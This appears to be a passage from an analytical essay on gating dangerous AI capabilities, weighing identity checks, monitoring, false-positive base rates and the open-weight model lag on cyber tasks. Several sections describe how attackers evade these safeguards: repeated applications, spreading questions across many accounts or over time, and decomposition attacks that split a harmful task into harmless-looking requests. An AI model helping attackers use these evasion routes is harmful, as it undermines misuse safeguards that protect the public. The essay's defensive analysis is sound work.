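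The check stops 98 percent of the malicious applicants but only 52 percent of the harm. A developer that published how often its check caught fake applicants would therefore also need to report how convincing they were.

### When one attacker is enough

In the hacking example, a developer might accept one criminal in 20 getting through. For a biological weapon, the more useful number is the chance that anyone gets through. Suppose ten attackers apply once each, and the check has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one passes.

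| | Check stops 95% of tries | Check stops 99% of tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten attackers, one try each | 40% | 10% |
| Ten attackers, five tries each | 92% | 39% |

Giving each attacker five independent tries cancels the benefit of improving the check from 95 to 99 percent, so the developer needs to remember whom it rejected. Honest applicants need a way to correct a mistake, and Anthropic lets rejected organisations reapply after a week. But a reviewer who can see the first application can ask why the company's address or research purpose has changed.

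The 92 percent figure is right only if the tries are independent, and in practice they won't be. If the same forged certificate fails every time, five tries are no better than one, and the chance stays near 40 percent. If the attackers learn from each rejection which document looked wrong, later tries will be more likely to succeed than the first, and 92 percent is too low.

Redwood Research wanted identity checks partly so that a banned user would struggle to open a second account. It also suggested treating a connection to a banned person as a warning sign in later checks, and perhaps banning close associates for a while. That would make it harder for an attacker to have a colleague apply instead, but it could also shut out a whole laboratory because of one member. None of these measures helps if the attacker applies to five different companies. Developers could share their lists of rejected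 applicants, but an honest applicant rejected by mistake at one company would then be flagged at all the others.

The same arithmetic applies to monitoring after approval. In Redwood Research's example, monitors have a 99.4 percent chance of catching an attacker before he gets the 100 answers he needs. With 200 such attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 70 percent. Redwood Research anticipated this objection. It proposed that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build weapons with the model, the developer must either shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

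This rule works well if the monitors do. If attackers come one after another, the developer reaches the limit when it catches the fourth, and the chance that any of those four slips past is only about 2 percent. But the rule counts only the attackers the developer catches. If the monitors caught just 5 percent of them, about 80 attackers would have tried before the fourth investigation opened, and about 76 of them would have succeeded. Because the rule is least reliable when monitoring is poor, the developer also needs red-team tests that don't depend on catching real attackers.

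### Why most alarms are false

Nearly all the requests that a safeguard classifier checks are harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, the false-positive rate that Wybitul cites for a set of Anthropic's classifiers. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 99 of these and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 500 is harmful.

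The cause is the small share of requests that are harmful (the low base rate). Catching the last 1 percent of harmful requests would hardly change the result. Cutting false positives by 90 percent would make about one flag in 50 correct, so a developer that wants meaningful flags should mainly work on reducing false positives.

Human reviewers can't easily sort out the flags either. At five minutes each, 50,000 flags take about 4,200 hours to review. A service with a million requests a day would produce that many flags every ten days and need more than 70 full-time reviewers.

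Verification helps because it adds information that isn't in the request. Suppose 80 percent of the wrongly flagged requests come from people who pass verification, while only 5 percent of the attackers' requests come from attackers who do. The developer then has three options for those 10 million requests:

| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 0 | 100 |
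| Block every flagged request | 50,000 | 1 |
| Answer flagged requests from verified users | 10,000 | 6 |

Compared with blocking everything, verification unlocks 40,000 honest requests and lets through about five more harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage a harmful answer does. Redwood Research's guess for hacking works out to $1,000 of damage per criminal query. At that rate, the five extra answers would do $5,000 of damage, or about 12 cents for each honest request, which makes the trade clearly worthwhile.

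Suppose instead that each of the five answers has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is $5 million, or $125 per honest request. Some vaccine research is worth that much, but most questions aren't. If the chance is one in 10,000, the cost is $12,500 per honest request. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of 100, so for the worst harms, the result depends heavily on a guess.

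### Tasks split into harmless-looking requests

These calculations also assume that a harmful request looks harmful. In a decomposition attack, which Glukhov and colleagues described in work from 2023 and 2024, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Wybitul notes that better resistance to jailbreaks doesn't solve this, because the attacker only asks questions that the model answers for everyone.

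One such question is very weak evidence, but a long series from the same person can be much stronger. Suppose a monitor flags 5 percent of an attacker's questions and 0.5 percent of an honest user's. After 200 questions, the attacker has about ten flags and the honest user about one. If the developer reviews every account with at least six flags, it reviews about 94 percent of attackers and about one honest user in 1,800. With one attacker among 100,000 users, roughly one review in 60 finds an attacker, and a small team can handle that workload.

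The attacker can defeat this by using more accounts. With 20 accounts and ten questions in each, hardly any account will reach six flags. Identity checks can therefore help even when they fail to keep the attacker out, because they make it harder to spread the questions over many accounts. An attacker can also spread the questions over time. If the developer deletes prompts after 30 days and the attacker asks 200 questions over a year, the stored prompts will include about 16 of them at any moment. The developer could keep a count of each user's flags for longer than the prompts, since the count would reveal much less about the user.

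The example is too optimistic in treating all honest users as alike. A virologist's ordinary questions may trigger the monitor as often as an attacker's, and then counting flags won't tell the two users apart. The reviewer would have to judge whether the questions fit the research the virologist described when applying.

Some American bank customers split their large payments, which is good evidence that people adapt to a rule that applies to each transaction separately. But it doesn't show how much crime the banks' identity checks prevent. Estimating that would require knowing how many criminals never tried to open an account, and how many used cash or a less careful bank instead.

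A comparison with banks probably also makes the AI programmes look better than they are. A launderer has to keep moving money through banks, so the banks have many chances to notice, and the receiving bank has a record too. Someone who wants a piece of knowledge may need to obtain it only once, and the developer can't see what happens to it afterwards.

### Why demand is a poor guide to harm

A developer learns quickly which capabilities people want, because they apply for access and complain about blocks. It learns much less about the harm those capabilities could do. Suppose people misuse one capability 1,000 times a year, doing 1 unit of harm each time, and misuse another once every 1,000 years on average, doing 10 million units. Misuse of the second causes an average of 10,000 units of harm a year, ten times as much as the first.

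Over ten years, the developer should expect to see about 10,000 misuses of the first capability and has a 99 percent chance of seeing none of the second. If it judged by experience, it would spend its whole safety budget on the less harmful one. Harm of this kind is called heavy-tailed. A few extreme events make up most of the total, so ordinary years are a poor guide to the average.

The number of requests for a capability helps in estimating the benefits of unlocking it, since 50,000 honest applicants would presumably gain more than 50 would. But it is almost no help in estimating the damage that the rarest user could do. A developer that unlocked capabilities in order of popularity could unlock one early whose worst misuse is rare but severe, and see nothing go wrong for decades.

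The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,000 years. If the disaster happens once in 10,000 years, the two capabilities are equally harmful on average, and if it happens once in 100,000 years, the second is only a tenth as harmful as the first. No developer could tell from its own records which rate is correct, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory trials with novices, tests of what the model can do, and intelligence about groups that want such weapons. This evidence is all uncertain, so an argument that rests on one precise probability of catastrophe deserves suspicion, whichever side it supports.

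A record of no known misuse also leaves the rate of malicious users uncertain. Suppose a programme has approved 3,000 users and knows of no misuse. If one user in 1,000 were malicious, the chance that all 3,000 would be honest is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. The developer can be reasonably confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower. In general, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of users, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million users with no misuse.

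Even the limit of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the developer would notice every case. If it notices only a tenth of them, the same clean record is compatible with a rate of 1 in 100, or 30 malicious users among the 3,000. A limit of 1 in 1,000 may be reassuring enough for ordinary hacking, but it provides almost no reassurance for a capability where one user could cause a catastrophe, because it still allows for three malicious users among the 3,000.

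### Cheap locks, deterrence and tracing

These numbers seem to count against gates, but supporters of gates have several replies. One is that restricting a capability few people need inconveniences few people. Wybitul makes this kind of argument with an estimate that pathogen questions make up 0.85 percent of queries.

This reply confuses two kinds of rarity. A lock hinders few honest users when honest use is rare, but the calculations above assume that malicious use is rare. The two often differ. In biology, for example, few people want a weapon, but many vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge. The reply works best for narrow knowledge that few honest scientists need, such as how to turn a pathogen into a weapon.

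Identity checks can also deter people from applying at all. If five of the ten attackers stay away because they know the developer will record their identity, the chance that at least one gets past a check that stops 95 percent of attackers falls from 40 percent to 23 percent. Redwood Research wanted passports on file partly so that the authorities could prosecute anyone who tried to build a weapon.

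A recent case from cybersecurity is at least consistent with deterrence. A researcher with access to GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's Daybreak programme found two critical flaws in PHP, software that runs on a large share of websites. *php2shell*, an article by the security company Hacktron, reports that many attackers scanned for the flaws after their disclosure in October 2026, but that the mass break-ins many people expected did not follow. Hacktron offers two hypotheses. The first is that crime is risky and stolen data are hard to sell. The second is that developers vet and monitor users of the models that could adapt the exploit to each new target, so a criminal who used them would be easy to trace.

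Either explanation could be right. Site owners may also have patched quickly, or attackers may have needed more time, since Hacktron wrote within days of the disclosure. The case does show that a published flaw doesn't automatically lead to mass attacks, so the number of attempts in the exposure formula can be low for reasons unrelated to a gate.

Tracing works better against harms that the same attacker repeats. A ransomware gang makes money from repeated attacks, so catching it after the third prevents the fourth. Catching someone after a pandemic has started prevents much less. The threat of prison also does little to deter a group that works for a government, or someone who doesn't expect to survive. So deterrence and tracing help most with frequent, moderate crime, which verification and monitoring already handle fairly well.

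### How long a gate can delay attackers

A gate on one company's model can at best delay attackers until they can get a similar model elsewhere. Open-weight models matter most because, once they are released, no one can verify who uses them or withdraw the models.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this delay for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, such as a 32-step intrusion into a company network, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

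Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. That estimate covers general ability, and the gap in cybersecurity seems to be larger. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability is not steadily closing either, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of around three months in October 2025, a little less than in May 2026.

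These estimates may be too low. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch AI's figure for general ability has the same bias, the gap is nearly eight months rather than four. The correction probably matters less for AISI, which used its own tasks. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

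The average gap between open and closed models can understate the gap on the hardest tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later took the lead among open models, but a joint test by CAISI and AISI found that it was still far behind the top American models on the most difficult exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of this work.

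Later tests of GLM-5.3 had similar results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular got it to complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Hacktron gave several models a working exploit for the PHP flaws and asked them to adapt it to a new target. Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded within hours, while GLM-5.3 had failed after more than 20 hours and two other open models made less progress. Hacktron tested only one task, and its researchers have worked with the restricted models.

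In other tests, open models came much closer to restricted ones. The testing company Vals had models break into two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing a WIRED report, says that an OpenAI model from the restricted Daybreak programme met about 81 percent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

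In a November test by the firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws the testers had planted in web applications, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* cautions that the results depend on the setup and don't show that the Chinese models are always better. The testers didn't include Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber.

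The two sets of results are reasonably consistent if open models have nearly caught up on common attacks but not on the most difficult ones. A gate would then delay attackers very little on common tasks, such as finding ordinary flaws in a website, while still inconveniencing honest users. It would delay attackers longest on capabilities like building new exploits against well-defended software, where only a few closed models do well.

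In June, Anthropic forecast that other companies would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. Mythos Preview was announced in April, so if open models stay four to seven months behind, one should have matched it between August and November 2026. Tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 don't show that either had matched it on the hardest tasks. AISI had warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Anthropic's somewhat longer forecast therefore looks reasonable so far, although it concerned AI companies in general and its period had hardly begun.

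### What defenders gain from the delay

Suppose attackers with access to a restricted capability would do 100 units of harm a month, and a gate prevents 95 percent of it. If an open model with the same capability comes out six months after the gated release, the gate will have prevented 570 units of harm by then. The attackers then download the open model, and the gate prevents no further harm.

The gate has a lasting benefit only if defenders fix flaws before attackers get an open model. If they fix nothing, it only postpones the disaster. If they fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, 34 percent are gone after four months and 47 percent after six. Attackers who then get an open model will find roughly a third to a half fewer flaws to exploit, for as long as the software stays in use.

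Some evidence suggests that defenders used the delay in 2026. Mediafax summarizes a study that compared 13 large American companies in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which couldn't join. After getting Mythos Preview, the 13 companies disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or about 36 more per company each month on a base of 29. But Anthropic chose those companies, and they may have differed from the Chinese firms in other ways. Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent. The study also counted disclosed flaws, not patches that users had installed.

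Installing fixes matters because a published fix can help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. An open model too weak to find a difficult flaw may therefore still exploit it once somebody else has found and fixed it.

Slow defenders will benefit least from any delay. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of a ransomware crew that can change its tactics in a week and a hospital that can't. The same article notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, so open models also reach defenders who would never get through a gate. A delay helps even less in biology, which has no equivalent of a quick patch.

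### Which harms suit a gate

GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* argues that developers and policymakers should generally prefer targeted measures, which reduce harm or respond to it, over blunt limits on what a model can do. It makes an exception for severe harm, where even a fairly blunt limit may be justified. The calculations here support the same conclusion and give some idea of when such a limit is justified.

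A gate suits harms that are frequent, limited in size and possible to repair, such as most hacking. If five criminals in 100 get through, the damage falls by about 95 percent, provided those five are no more capable than the rest. The developer sees enough attacks to learn from them, a ban prevents later attacks, and victims can restore their systems. Many honest people also need the capability, so locking it for everyone would hold back a lot of legitimate work. A gate is less suited to preventing an attack on a power grid, so it makes sense to keep some actions blocked even for verified users, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

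Locking a capability for everyone makes more sense when one successful misuse would be intolerable and few honest users need the capability. Detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous, or with turning it into a weapon, meets both conditions. To keep the chance that any of ten attackers gets through below 1 percent, a check would have to stop each attacker about 99.9 percent of the time. If each attacker had five independent tries, it would have to stop about 99.98 percent of attempts. No developer has published evidence that its vetting is close to that reliable, least of all against state programmes.

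Much of virology and toxicology lies between these cases. There, verifying users seems better than either opening access by default or blocking it completely, but only if the developer also monitors each person's requests over months. The developer should set the limits based on how much damage the worst plausible user could do, not on how many people have asked for access.

Even a complete lock covers only one developer's models. A commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* who tests models for biological risks guessed that restoring knowledge missing from an open-weight model would take less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train it. If the guess is roughly right, a lock on the best closed models protects people only until someone publishes an equally capable open one.
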